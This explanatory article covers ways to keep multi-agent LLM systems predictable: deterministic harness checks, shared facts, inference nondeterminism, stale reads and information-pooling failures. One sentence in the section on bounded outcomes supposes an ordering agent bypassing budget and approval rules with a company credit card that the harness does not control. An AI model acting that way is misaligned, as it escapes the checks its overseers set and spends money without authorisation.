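# Deterministic checks and shared facts as ways to keep multi-agent AI systems predictable

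## What does it mean for a multi-agent AI system to be predictable?

A multi-agent AI system is software in which several AI agents work on one task, or on separate tasks that involve the same files, records or money. An agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a database query or a payment service, and reading their results. Organisations use such agents to write code, schedule cloud operations and manage financial workflows. They want the results to be as predictable as those of ordinary software, but a language model may give different answers to the same question, and several agents can each reason soundly while acting on different information.

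One response leaves the models as they are and puts more of the work into the program code around them. That code passes information to the agents in fixed formats, supplies all of them with the same authoritative facts, and decides which of their actions take effect. Security guidance has been slow to deal with the underlying problem. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats in nine categories, on a three-point scale where they expected an average of at least 2. Non-determinism came last, with a mean of 1.231. (A generative model drafted the threats and human experts reviewed them, so the list itself is open to argument.)

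### The parts of the system

Suppose a workshop needs ten steel brackets and hands the purchase to three agents. A pricing agent collects quotes from suppliers, an approval agent judges whether a quote is acceptable, and an ordering agent places the order. The project has $500 left.

To choose an agent's next step, its model uses a context, which is all the input it has at that moment, including instructions, documents, messages and earlier tool results. The harness, the ordinary program code around the models, assembles that context. The model then produces only text. If that text contains a request to order ten brackets at $48 each, the order isn't placed until the harness recognises the request as a tool call and runs it.

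In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents vary, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) write one round of this loop as S → Y → A → O → S′. The model generates an output Y from the current state S, the harness parses Y into an action A, the tool or the outside world returns an observation O, and the harness updates the state to S′, which starts the next round. A small difference in Y can lead to a different action, which leads to a different observation, and so on through the rest of the run.

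With three agents, three such loops run over the same shared state, meaning anything that more than one agent reads or changes. In the workshop, this is the drawing of the bracket, the quotes, the approvals and the $500. A proposal is an action that an agent has asked for but that has not yet taken effect. The commit is the moment when the harness accepts a proposal and the shared state changes. Program code can intervene between the proposal and the commit.

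### Three meanings of "predictable"

People who ask for a predictable system may want any of three things. Repeatability means that the same input always gives the same output. Bounded outcomes means that results stay within stated limits, such as a $500 spending cap or required approval for every order, whatever the agents write. Replayability means that someone can reconstruct a run and explain how it reached its result.

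A system can have one of these properties without the others. An ordering agent that always stays within budget but words its request differently every morning is bounded but not repeatable. If it placed the same unauthorised order every morning, it would be repeatable even though it broke its limits. A complete log lets people explain an overspend afterwards, but doesn't prevent it.

Fixed code can guarantee bounded outcomes under two conditions. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026), a single-author preprint from the company Tote AI, sets them out in a short argument that does not rely on its experiments. The harness must have enough information to tell valid proposals from invalid ones, and it must check and apply each proposal in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two $300 purchases could each pass a check against a $500 limit because the code checked both before recording either. If both conditions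 hold, every accepted action is valid, no matter how often the model proposes invalid ones. A weaker model will have more proposals rejected and make less progress, but the system will be no less safe.

The guarantee covers only what the rules check and the harness controls. An order for ten brackets of the wrong kind can satisfy every budget and approval rule, and an agent can bypass those rules by using a company credit card that the harness does not control.

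Code can also provide most of replayability, because the harness can keep the records. Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging the constructed context, the model's output, the parsed action, the tool call and its result, the validation outcome, any retries and each state update. A replay can then run without calling the model, because the recorded proposals go through the same rules against the same recorded state and produce the same commits. The log shows what context the ordering agent received and which rule allowed the order, but it doesn't establish why the model preferred one supplier to another.

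Repeatability is different, because it depends on the machinery that runs the model. The harness usually has no control over that.

### Why the same prompt can give different text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step the model assigns a raw score z to every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

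p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example in which a support agent has four possible next steps, each with a score: looking up the order (2.5), escalating (1.35), asking a question (1.0) and refusing (−1.0). At a temperature of T = 1, the lookup has a probability of about 64% and escalation about 20%. Ordinary generation draws at random from these probabilities, so about one run in five would escalate. At T = 0.5, the lookup's probability rises to 87%. Setting the temperature to 0 is the usual way to switch off the random draw, and the software then takes the highest-scoring token every time.

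In theory that makes the output repeatable, but in practice it often does not. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The same matrix multiplication, run a thousand times on the same graphics processor, gave identical results down to the last bit. This is evidence against the common explanation that outputs vary because the processor's many parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order.

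The outputs varied because of other users' requests. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch rises and falls with demand. The low-level routines split up their sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding and so, very slightly, the tokens' scores. When two tokens are almost tied, that is enough to swap their order, and the model then generates the rest of the text from a different beginning.

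To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab prompted one large open model, Qwen3-235B, with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The runs produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and eight gave it as New York City. The lab then replaced the routines with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts were identical.

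So repeatable inference is possible, but it is slower. In a separate speed test by the same lab, a job that took 26 seconds with default settings took 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 after one improvement. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that if one request in a batch needs determinism, the whole batch has to use the slower routines, and throughput fell by 56%. Serving programs now offer the method as an option. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes one such mode, and vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documents another, still in beta in late 2026, with a list of tested open models. Answers can also vary for reasons other than batching. Servers save work by reusing stored computations for the opening of a prompt, and that reuse can change the answer. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examined this effect by sending requests one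 at a time.

Customers of a hosted model may not be able to set its temperature. Anthropic, for example, tells developers to leave the setting out of requests to its Claude Fable 5.2 model.

For agents, the question is whether variation in text turns into variation in what they do. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents, ten for each task and configuration. At temperature 0, one model still solved anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2% of the same 500 tasks, depending on the run. Another solved 31.4% on average at temperature 1 and only 20.4% at temperature 0, so turning off the randomness made that agent worse without making it repeatable. (A third, larger model performed about equally well either way.)

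How much variation between runs matters depends on where it occurs. Across six models, 19 tasks and 1,140 runs, *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents reliably called the same tools in the same order but varied in the details they filled in. Those details had no significant bearing on success. This is reassuring for a search query, but less so for medicine or for a purchase, where the details are the quantity and price.

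In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran clinical agents five times on identical inputs. With an 8-billion-parameter model at temperature 0.7, 43 of the 50 tasks led to at least one medical order, and in all 43 the set of orders differed between runs. In 26, the agent placed an order on some runs and none on others, and in 28 it changed a coded value, a dose or the substance to be measured. The models were small and compressed, so these rates are weak evidence about stronger models. When the researchers ran models on their own computers and decoded without random sampling, the results were exactly reproducible.

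### Why repeatable models would not be enough

Even if every model gave identical text for an identical context, agents in a team could still act differently, because they seldom have identical contexts. They have different instructions, read different documents and look things up at different times. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random numbers does not stop a web page or a database row from changing. Repeatability also does not guarantee that two nearly identical contexts will lead to similar actions, since even a reordered message is a new input.

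In the workshop, the pricing agent obtains its quote of $48 for version 3 of the drawing. An engineer then issues version 4, with a thicker plate. The ordering agent still has the old quote in its context, so it orders at a price that no longer applies to the part the workshop needs. Each agent acted sensibly on the information it had, and perfectly repeatable models would place the same wrong order again. Heng uses a similar case, in which design, fabrication and cost agents work on the same beam and an order is based on a quote for a superseded version. Acting on a value that has changed since the agent read it is called a stale read, and it is one of several ways in which agents come to hold different facts.

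Repeatability can even be a disadvantage when an agent lacks a fact. If the ordering agent's context omits the remaining budget, a project with $500 left and a project with $50 left look the same to it, so a repeatable agent must do the same thing in both. Ordering the brackets would overspend the $50 budget, and holding back would leave the $500 project without brackets it could afford.

### Models propose, code decides

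The approach has three parts, aimed at different failures. One is structured input, which passes information to an agent in fields fixed by a schema, a machine-readable definition of a record's fields and their allowed values. If a supplier's email says "about 480 for the lot", an agent could mistake that total for a unit price. A structured quote makes this mistake less likely because it has separate fields for unit price, currency, quantity and drawing version, though the values in those fields can still be wrong or out of date.

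A shared fact is a statement that the system treats as authoritative and supplies to every agent that needs it. If the current drawing version is a shared fact, the system gives it to both the pricing and ordering agents, so they don't have to rely on whichever version each last saw in a message. They may still overlook it or draw a poor conclusion from it.

The last ingredient, the deterministic check, is a rule in program code that always returns the same verdict for the same proposal and state. It is meant to stop an invalid action from taking effect when the other measures have not kept an agent from proposing it.

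The bracket order shows how the three work together. The ordering agent proposes ten brackets at $48 each, citing the quote and version 3 of the drawing. The harness checks that every required field is present, that an approval exists for that quote, that version 3 is still the current drawing, and that $480 fits within the remaining budget. Version 4 has replaced version 3, so the harness refuses the order and returns the reason as the result of the agent's tool call. The pricing agent requests a new quote and gets $53 each. The next proposal, for $530, fails because it exceeds the remaining budget. The agents can then look for a cheaper supplier, or a person can raise the limit. The models' wording may vary at each step, but this can't get an order past the rules.

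In Heng's division of labour, models make proposals and the harness decides whether to accept, repair or reject them. The models still interpret vague requests, find suppliers and recover from refusals, because fixed code does these jobs badly. Based on their study of random variation, Hydari and Iqbal similarly recommend validating actions and their arguments before execution, especially where they affect customers, money or security.

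The rules have to test the right thing, which is easy to get wrong. The medical benchmark that Bellibatlu and colleagues used checks only that an agent's order is well-formed data, then reports success without sending the order anywhere. The researchers found that some orders were addressed to a destination that the real record server rejects. Because the benchmark had reported success, the agent had no reason to try again.

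The harness also has to record enough detail. If it records only that some money is left, it cannot distinguish a balance of $500 from one of $50, so it must either allow a $480 order that might overspend or refuse one that might be fine. Heng notes that refusing everything would be perfectly safe but useless, so a harness should be judged by the valid work it allows as well as the invalid actions it stops.

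A manager agent is another model that reviews what the other agents propose. Its context can be as incomplete as theirs, and its verdict can change from one run to the next. It is therefore one more source of proposals, and something else still has to enforce the budget. For questions that nobody can write down as a rule, such as whether a new supplier seems trustworthy, a model or a person may be the only option.

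## How do capable agents come to act on different facts?

Suppose the workshop's ordering agent places an order it shouldn't have. Perhaps no agent ever saw the remaining budget, because nobody had connected the system to the accounts. Perhaps the pricing agent had read that the supplier closes for August but didn't mention it. The drawing may have moved from version 3 to version 4 after the ordering agent looked at it. Or perhaps the pricing agent did report that the quote would expire on Friday, but after a long discussion of suppliers, the agents agreed on a summary that included only that the quote was good.

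Four different causes can lead capable agents to act on different facts: nobody supplied the fact, one agent held it and did not pass it on, it changed after an agent read it, or the agents lost it in discussion. Each ends in a bad order, so someone has to go through the log to tell them apart by finding where the correct fact was when the agent acted. The repair depends on the cause. For example, reminding agents to share their information does not help if none of them has seen the budget.

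### Facts that nobody supplied

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how a missing source of facts can affect failure rates. They ran groups of open-weight models through 7,300 tasks in medicine, finance, coding, ethics and other fields. The agents answered, read one another's answers and revised their own over several rounds. On two sets of questions whose answers combine facts from several documents, groups without a search tool failed 74.6% of the time, while groups that could retrieve relevant text failed 36.4% of the time.

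The researchers changed one feature at a time and kept the questions the same, so the comparison is fairly clean. No other feature had as large an effect. Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and neither did putting one agent in charge or giving the agents explicit roles. Larger groups made fewer reasoning errors but more often suppressed a correct minority answer. Adding agents also doesn't supply a document that every agent lacks.

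### Facts that one agent holds and does not pass on

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which one unshared detail was enough to make a task fail. A supervisor agent was trying to log in to a service through a second agent, the Phone Agent. The Phone Agent had the required username format but didn't pass it on, and the supervisor didn't ask for it. The logins failed repeatedly, and the agents didn't complete the task.

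Cemri and colleagues argue that standard message formats will not fix this kind of failure, because they saw it among agents that were already exchanging plain language within one framework. They think the agents failed to work out what the others needed to know. A schema with a required field for the username format would have helped here, but only if a designer had foreseen the need for one.

Sometimes an agent does its part, but the program code fails to pass information to the agent that needs it. Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) collected bug reports from developers of multi-agent systems in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. One developer found that the second agent in a sequence often could not see what the first had stored for it. Another reported that agents kept using the placeholder address example.com instead of the domain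 given for the task.

Psychologists have studied the human version of the problem since 1985 with a test called a hidden profile. Every member of a group receives the same set of facts, which favours a wrong answer, plus some private facts. The group can find the right answer only by combining the private facts. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of these studies, which found that groups spent much more of their discussion on the facts everyone had than on the private ones, and found the right answer less often than groups whose members had all the facts.

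Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) turned the test into HiddenBench, a benchmark for language models, in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. In one of its 65 tasks, four agents must choose where to evacuate people. All four receive the same seven facts. West City, across a bridge, has stocked hotels, and East Town, beyond a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. North Hill has only a school without privacy, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to it, though there is also a driveway. On these facts, North Hill looks like the worst choice.

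Each agent also has one private fact. One knows that the river is just below the bridge, another that a dam upstream is about to release water, a third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a huge fire is blocking that truck. The two facts about water rule out the bridge and the two about the truck rule out the tunnel, which leaves North Hill. No agent can work this out alone, and nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

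Across 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families, groups whose members each had only some of the facts chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time. The best performer, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1% in groups and about 98% alone. A model's size and its accuracy alone were poor predictors of how well it did in a group.

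To find the weak point, Li and colleagues varied the conditions for one model, GPT-4.1, on three tasks:

| Condition | Correct |
|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 23.3% |
| An extra agent summarises the discussion after each round | 10.0% |
| Agents know that their information may differ | 36.7% |
| Agents have instructions to share all their information | 46.7% |
| One agent in four has instructions to dissent | 49.2% |
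| Every agent discloses all its facts in the first round | 96.7% |
| One agent with all the facts, without discussion | 73.3% |

The jump to 96.7% shows that the agents could reason with the private facts once they had them, but they were bad at bringing them up. Instructing them to share everything closed less than half of the gap to the score under forced disclosure, so an instruction is a poor substitute for a procedure that requires disclosure. Longer discussion did not solve the problem either, since accuracy peaked at 15 rounds and had fallen to 13.3% by 20. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) treats such experiments as having settled that pooling fails and that structured disclosure helps.

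People also struggled with these three tasks. Human groups went from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start. For GPT-4.1 the corresponding figures were 0.8%, 23.3% and 73.3%.

The benchmark doesn't measure how often agents fall into such a trap in ordinary work, because the researchers built one into every task. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks, and the researchers kept a task only if GPT-4.1 usually solved it with all the facts and rarely solved it with only its own share. This selection created part of the gap. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may share more facts without being asked.

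In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) tested how well two agents work together when each can see which facts it is missing. They gave the agents copies of the same six-by-six maze, with about half the cells in each copy replaced by question marks. Together the copies showed the whole maze. The agents could talk freely for up to 50 turns, but both had to agree on each move. The score was the fraction of the shortest route they covered, so reaching the goal counted as 1.

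The study covered 32 models. As a control, a single agent received both half-maps, which separates the difficulty of combining two maps from the difficulty of working with a partner. About a third of the models did significantly worse with two half-maps than with one complete map. Nearly all of them did worse again when they worked with a copy of themselves. Two copies of OpenAI's o3 scored 0.88 on average, while two copies of the smaller gpt-4.1-mini, which could solve such mazes alone, scored 0.39.

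Their opening messages suggest why. In the sample exchange, o3 began by listing every cell it could see, explained how it numbered rows and columns, and asked for the cells it was missing. gpt-4.1-mini described only the cells next to the start and asked what its partner could see there. Together, the two models scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when gpt-4.1-mini did. The smaller model's results also improved substantially when o3 wrote only the opening message and a second copy of gpt-4.1-mini then took its place.

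Withheld facts explain only part of this gap. Some pairs exchanged their maps and still failed because one agent wrote positions as row and column and the other read them as column and row. Other agents misread their own maps or deferred to a partner who was wrong. Davidson and colleagues expect the same difficulties when each coding agent can access only some of a project's files.

### Facts that change after an agent reads them

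An agent can receive every fact it needs and still be out of date when it acts. Database designers have long used concurrency control to manage programs that read and change the same records at the same time. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that many apparent failures of communication between agents are really concurrency control problems.

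Language models make the problem worse because they are slow. A tool call may finish in milliseconds, but a model can take seconds or minutes to decide on its next step. During that time, other agents can change the shared state several times while the model's context still holds the old values.

The main example in *Position* involves two coding agents in one project. A file called utils.py contains a function named f_A. Suppose agent A reads the file at 10:00 and starts writing main.py, which will import and call f_A. At 10:02 agent B, which is tidying up the code, renames the function to func_A. Even if B searches the whole project for the old name, it finds no uses in main.py, because A has not saved that file yet. A saves it at 10:04. When someone runs the program, it stops with an error because Python cannot import the name f_A from utils, as the slides for *Position* show.

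A's code was correct for the file A had read, and B's change was correct for the project as it stood at 10:02. The two agents edited different files, so a tool that checks only for overlapping edits would find no conflict. The harness could catch the problem if it recorded what A had read and compared that with the current files before accepting A's work.

This is a stale read, the first of four timing hazards that Yang and colleagues describe. It also happens when an agent builds a program around the addresses in a configuration file while another agent is replacing them.

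In a lost update, two agents read the same version of a file. One speeds up a function, the other fixes a bug elsewhere in the file, and both save the entire file. The later save erases the other agent's change because it contains the old version of that code. Both changes may be correct, and no error message appears. In a similar case from the bug reports that Rehman and colleagues collected, a system running several agents in parallel failed to combine their updates, so some of their contributions were missing from the final record.

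A stale correction occurs when one agent sends out a plan, a second sends a correction, and a third starts work before the correction reaches it. In the workshop, the ordering agent might buy ten brackets while a message changing the number to twelve is still on its way. Anyone who reads the complete conversation afterwards will see the right number and may wrongly conclude that the ordering agent ignored an instruction.

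The last hazard, a mismatch between actions and messages, occurs where agents both talk and change their surroundings, as in experiments set in the game Minecraft. For example, an agent may tell a partner that it has left a path clear, but a third agent may build a wall across the path before the partner acts on the message. The message is then out of date, even though it was true when the agent sent it and the partner understood it correctly.

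All four hazards require shared state that changes while agents are thinking. Yang and colleagues accept that agents with entirely separate inputs run less risk, and that poor reasoning or planning may be the bigger problem for them. When agents do share files, performance can drop considerably. The paper cites a coding system, CAID, that scored 63.3% when each agent worked in its own copy of the files and 55.5% when all of them worked in the same folder, slightly below the 57.2% scored by a single agent.

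### Facts that agents lose in discussion

Discussion can remove information as well as spread it. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked individual facts through conversations between agents. They used 710 moral disputes from Reddit, in which users ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,044 news stories on contested public issues. OpenAI's GPT-5 split each background text into short factual statements and marked a statement as critical if omitting it could change how a reader would judge the issue.

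Each agent received some of the facts and an initial yes-or-no position on the question. The agents then discussed the question for three rounds. In some groups every agent received every other agent's replies, while in others messages passed along a chain or through a branching tree. All the agents in a group normally used the same model (GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5). After each round the researchers checked which of the original facts still appeared in any agent's answer.

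Before the discussion, the agents could state almost all of their facts. After three rounds, about 22% to 72% of the critical facts were missing from every agent's answer, depending on the model, the type of case and the pattern of communication. GPT-4.1 lost the most, and losses were generally greater on the news stories. The agents tended to keep general statements and lose specific details.

A model might drop facts just by rewriting its answer three times, so the researchers also had agents go through three rounds on their own. On the news stories, GPT-4.1 lost 19.2% of the critical facts without contact between agents and 67.8% when agents could read all of each other's replies, so most of the loss came from the exchange. The agents' positions also moved closer together as the facts disappeared, so a group could look more certain while its answers contained less evidence.

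How much this matters depends on what counts as a loss. A fact missing from an agent's last answer may still be in its context, and omitting some facts is part of summarizing well. Which facts are "critical" is also partly a matter of opinion. Three people who checked GPT-5's labels agreed with them about 77% of the time and only moderately with one another.

In a further test, Wan and colleagues gave groups of agents moral cases that had a clear answer and that a single model got right when it had the full story. The groups reached the wrong verdict in 19.2% of these cases. Lost facts could explain this, but so could pressure from other agents or the positions the agents started with.

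Simple changes to the group did not solve the problem. Agents told to be stubborn kept their different opinions but lost facts at about the same rate. On the news stories, a group that combined GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of the critical facts, while a group of three GPT models kept 35.7%. The choice of model, rather than variety, may explain most of this difference, because a fully connected group using only Gemini 3 kept 64.8% and one using only Qwen 3.5 kept 71.5%.

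### How common are these failures?

The most quoted figures come from Cemri and colleagues, who collected 1,642 records of complete runs from seven open-source frameworks working on coding, mathematics and general tasks. Six experts first read about 150 of the records closely and listed 14 types of failure. Three annotators refined the definitions until they agreed closely on how to apply them, and OpenAI's o1 language model then labelled the full collection.

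Between 41% and 86.7% of tasks failed, depending on the framework. These rates are now mainly of historical interest, because most of the runs used models that are several generations old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The share of each type of failure may be less dated. About 32% of the recorded failures were "inter-agent misalignment", the study's term for breakdowns between agents.

That share does not measure how often agents act on different facts. In its largest component, 13.2% of all failures, agents' actions did not match their own stated reasoning. In another 7.4%, agents drifted away from the task. Withholding information accounts for only 0.85%, and ignoring another agent's input for 1.9%. In a further 6.8%, agents went ahead on a wrong assumption instead of asking, which could involve a missing fact or just a bad guess. Loss of context, at 2.8%, is counted separately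 as a fault in system design. No category covers facts that changed after an agent had read them. Cemri and colleagues note that the same symptom, such as missing information, can have several causes.

Yang and colleagues nevertheless cite an inter-agent misalignment figure of 36.9% from the same project as evidence of timing problems, and attribute the misalignment to stale reads and inconsistent state. The breakdown does not support that explanation, since an agent can contradict its own reasoning without having read anything out of date. They also cite the Silo-Bench benchmark, where 37.2% of failures came from agents submitting an answer too early and 29.9% from agents failing to agree. Timing could explain both, but so could overconfidence or poor reasoning.

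Having the right information is often not enough, judging by the 3,211 failed debates that Pitre and colleagues analysed. In 94.9% of them, the agents failed to recover from an error, in many cases after a correction or new evidence had come up in the discussion. Mistakes in reasoning and in the use of evidence were about equally common in successful and failed debates. The failed debates differed in that the group settled on a wrong answer and kept it. An agent that ignores a fact in its context has a different problem from one that never received it, and repeating the fact may not help.

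The bug reports are the nearest thing to a count from practice. Rehman and colleagues searched 22,848 closed reports from 21 popular open-source projects and identified 944 about the workings of multi-agent systems. Of these, 14.7% involved problems with memory and shared state, including 42 that described agents losing shared context and 36 that described agents unable to see an update or working from different versions of the same state. Together, those two types make up about 8% of the 944.

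Bug reports probably undercount such failures. A broken import stops the program, so a developer looks for the cause, but an order based on last week's quote goes through without an error message. The usual benchmarks don't isolate these failures either. Yang and colleagues point out that such benchmarks report overall success rates, which can't separate the effects of a weak model from those of a badly timed read. They call for tests that vary how often agents compete for the same resources and count the resulting conflicts.

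## When can better reasoning make up for a missing fact?

If the workshop's ordering agent keeps overspending, its owner can pay for a stronger model or connect the agent to the accounts. A stronger model may calculate the balance correctly where a weaker one makes mistakes, provided the agent's context contains the necessary information, such as last month's balance and every purchase since. If the context contains no information about the balance, a stronger model can't work it out either.

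Heng turns this into a theorem that gives the exact condition under which an agent can always act validly. The mathematics is short, but it is harder to say when a real task meets the theorem's assumptions.

### The look-alike theorem

A world x is a complete possible situation. In that world, the agent has an observation Ω(x), which for a language model is its context, and C(x) is the set of valid actions. Two worlds look alike if they produce the same observation. A policy is a rule that picks one action for each observation.

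The theorem is that an always-valid policy exists exactly when, for every observation y, all the worlds that produce y share at least one valid action. In symbols, the intersection of C(x) over all x with Ω(x) = y must be nonempty for every y.

To prove this, suppose first that an always-valid policy exists. Its action depends only on the observation y, so it picks the same action in every world that produces y, and that action must be valid in all of them. Now suppose instead that, for each observation, some action is valid in every world that produces it. Choosing one such action for each observation gives a policy that is valid in every world.

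If an ordering agent cannot see whether $500 or $50 is left, the definition of a valid action determines whether any action is valid in both cases. If the agent must buy the ten brackets whenever the project can afford them, and otherwise buy nothing, no action is valid in both. If it only has to stay within budget, buying nothing is valid in both, and so is buying a single bracket for $48. If asking a person for the balance also counts as valid, the agent can ask. A good reasoner may find a shared valid action that a poor one misses, and the theorem rules out success only when no such action exists.

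Heng shows that the same condition applies even when any action within a chosen margin of the best one counts as valid.

### Where the idea comes from

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, encountered this problem decades ago. Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, studied a block-stacking program that could attend to only two places in a scene at a time. Different arrangements of blocks could therefore give it the same internal picture, which they called perceptual aliasing. In a small task with eight states, two of which looked alike, a learning program that started with the best policy moved away from it. Chrisman (1992), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing*, gives the example of a robot that sees only forward and should back up only if there is a battery charger behind it. Chrisman's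 remedy was a model that tracks what the robot cannot currently see.

Distributed computing, the study of programs that run on separate machines, has a closely related theorem. In *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, Moses (2016) proves that if a condition must be true whenever an agent takes an action, the agent must know the condition when it acts. In this technical sense, an agent knows a condition if it holds in every situation the agent cannot distinguish from the present one. Suppose a bank requires its cash machines to pay only customers with enough money. Alice has plenty, but the machine has lost its connection to the bank, so it has to refuse her. If it paid her, it would also pay her when her account was empty, because it cannot tell the two situations apart.

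Under Moses's definition, an agent counts as knowing whatever its information implies, even if it could never do the calculation. Better reasoning can help an agent reach conclusions it had missed, but only those its information already implies.

The principle covers actions that an agent's information fully determines. Language models usually sample their output at random, so Heng gives a further argument to cover them. Heng credits both older traditions. The results Heng claims as new are the exact condition for choosing a valid action and the limits on what randomness, hints and tools can add.

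### How far guessing and hints can go

Suppose k worlds look alike and no action is valid in more than one of them. The agent has the same context in each, so it chooses each action with the same probability in each. Let p₁ be the probability that its choice is valid in world 1, p₂ the probability that it is valid in world 2, and so on. No action counts towards two of these probabilities, so

p₁ + p₂ + … + p_k ≤ 1.

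If the agent's probability of success were greater than 1/k in every one of the k worlds, those probabilities would sum to more than 1. So in at least one world, the agent succeeds with probability at most 1/k. It can reach 1/k in every world by listing one valid action for each world and choosing one at random, with each equally likely.

Guessing works better when valid actions partly overlap. Suppose an agent can't tell apart three worlds whose valid actions are {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}. Any fixed choice fails in one of them, but picking a, b or c with equal probability succeeds two-thirds of the time in each.

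These limits concern the worst case. If nine in ten projects can afford the brackets, an agent that always orders them will be right nine times in ten overall, but always wrong for the projects that can't. That may be acceptable for a purchase the workshop can return. A model that better predicts which situations are common has an advantage here, and the 1/k limit applies to its average success only if the worlds are equally likely.

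A hint reduces the number of worlds that look alike to the agent. If eight worlds each need a different action, the agent can guarantee a success rate of only 1/8. A one-bit hint, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question, divides the worlds into two groups. An even split of four and four gives the best guarantee, 1/4. If the hint instead separates one world from the other seven, the agent always succeeds in that world but can guarantee only 1/7 in the others. When all eight worlds are equally likely, the average success rate is 1/4 with either split.

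Two bits can divide the eight worlds into pairs, which raises the guarantee to 1/2, and three bits can identify the world exactly. In general, for k such worlds, a hint of b bits allows a guarantee of at most 1/⌈k/2ᵇ⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The best possible guarantee is never between 1/2 and 1, because if any two of these worlds still look alike, the agent can do no better than choose between them at random.

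### What extra agents and tools can add

When several agents discuss the problem, each agent's first message depends only on what that agent has seen, and each later message depends on that and the messages before it. What the agents saw at the start therefore determines the whole conversation and the final decision. If each agent sees the same thing in two possible worlds, the agents will hold the same conversation and reach the same decision in both. Random sampling doesn't change this, because the argument works for any fixed set of random draws.

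The limit applies to everything the agents have seen as a group, which can be much more than any one of them has seen. Agents can learn facts from each other through conversation, but not facts that none of them has. In the evacuation task described earlier, for example, the agents together held all the deciding facts and only had to share them.

An agent can learn something even from not receiving a message. In one of Moses's examples, four agents in a line each hold a number, and the agent at one end must print the largest. Every message takes one time step, and agents forward a number only if it is larger than any they have sent before. If no further message has arrived after three steps, the end agent can conclude that it already has the largest number. It can do so only because the other agents have seen their own numbers and would have reported a larger one. *Null Messages, Information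 and Coordination* (2022) analyses what programs can learn from unsent messages.

Separate roles can help if they bring in separate information. Heng re-analysed published runs from TeamBench, a benchmark that divides a job between a planner, an executor and a verifier with different permissions. Across 164 matched combinations of model and task, full teams passed 13.4 percentage points more often than a single agent that lacked the task specification. When runs whose only fault was a missing sign-off were counted as passes, the team passed 36.0% of the time and a single agent with all the information passed 31.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. These results fit the theorem, but the conditions also differed in how much computation the agents could use, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of information.

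Reviewers face a related limit. Hu points out in *One Axis, No Brake* that a correction from another agent does harm exactly when the original answer was right. To block only the harmful corrections, a system would already have to know whether the original answer was right, so adding a reviewer does not by itself provide a way to tell good corrections from bad ones.

Unlike reasoning, a tool gives the agent a new observation. Tools guarantee success if some sequence of queries can divide the look-alike worlds into groups that each share a valid action. The ordering agent can do this by looking up the workshop's bank balance, but not by searching the supplier's catalogue, which is the same whatever the balance is. A stronger model may be better at choosing what to look up, so reasoning can help an agent obtain a fact that it can't deduce. Heng assumes in the proof that queries have no side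 effects. If each lookup costs money from the same budget, the agent may run out of money before it has its answer.

### The hidden-event experiment

To test these predictions, Heng built 40 tasks around a log of 60 events in which three teams make, undo and reapply changes to one shared setting. The agent has to name the version now in force, because the server accepts a new change only if it builds on that version. Each task has one form with the last event visible and one with it hidden. The last event is one of three operations, and each leaves a different version in force. When that event is hidden, the prompt is identical in all three cases, so a guess has a one in three chance of being right, which comes to about 13 of the 40 tasks.

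All the agents used the same model, OpenAI's gpt-6-sol. Heng fixed the tasks before scoring any answers.

| Condition | Correct, event visible | Correct, event hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort | 40 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| Medium reasoning effort | 40 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
| High reasoning effort | 40 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| A planner and a verifier | 40 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Majority vote over five samples | 40 of 40 | 13 of 39 |
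| Query tool that cannot reveal the event | 40 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Query tool that can read any event | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| One sentence naming the version in force | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

(A technical error removed one task from the majority vote.) None of the scores between 12 and 17 is significantly above chance. With 40 tasks, the scores alone can't rule out a small advantage, but the design does, because identical prompts can't reveal which of three equally likely events occurred. The low scores therefore mainly confirm that the prompts did not leak the answer.

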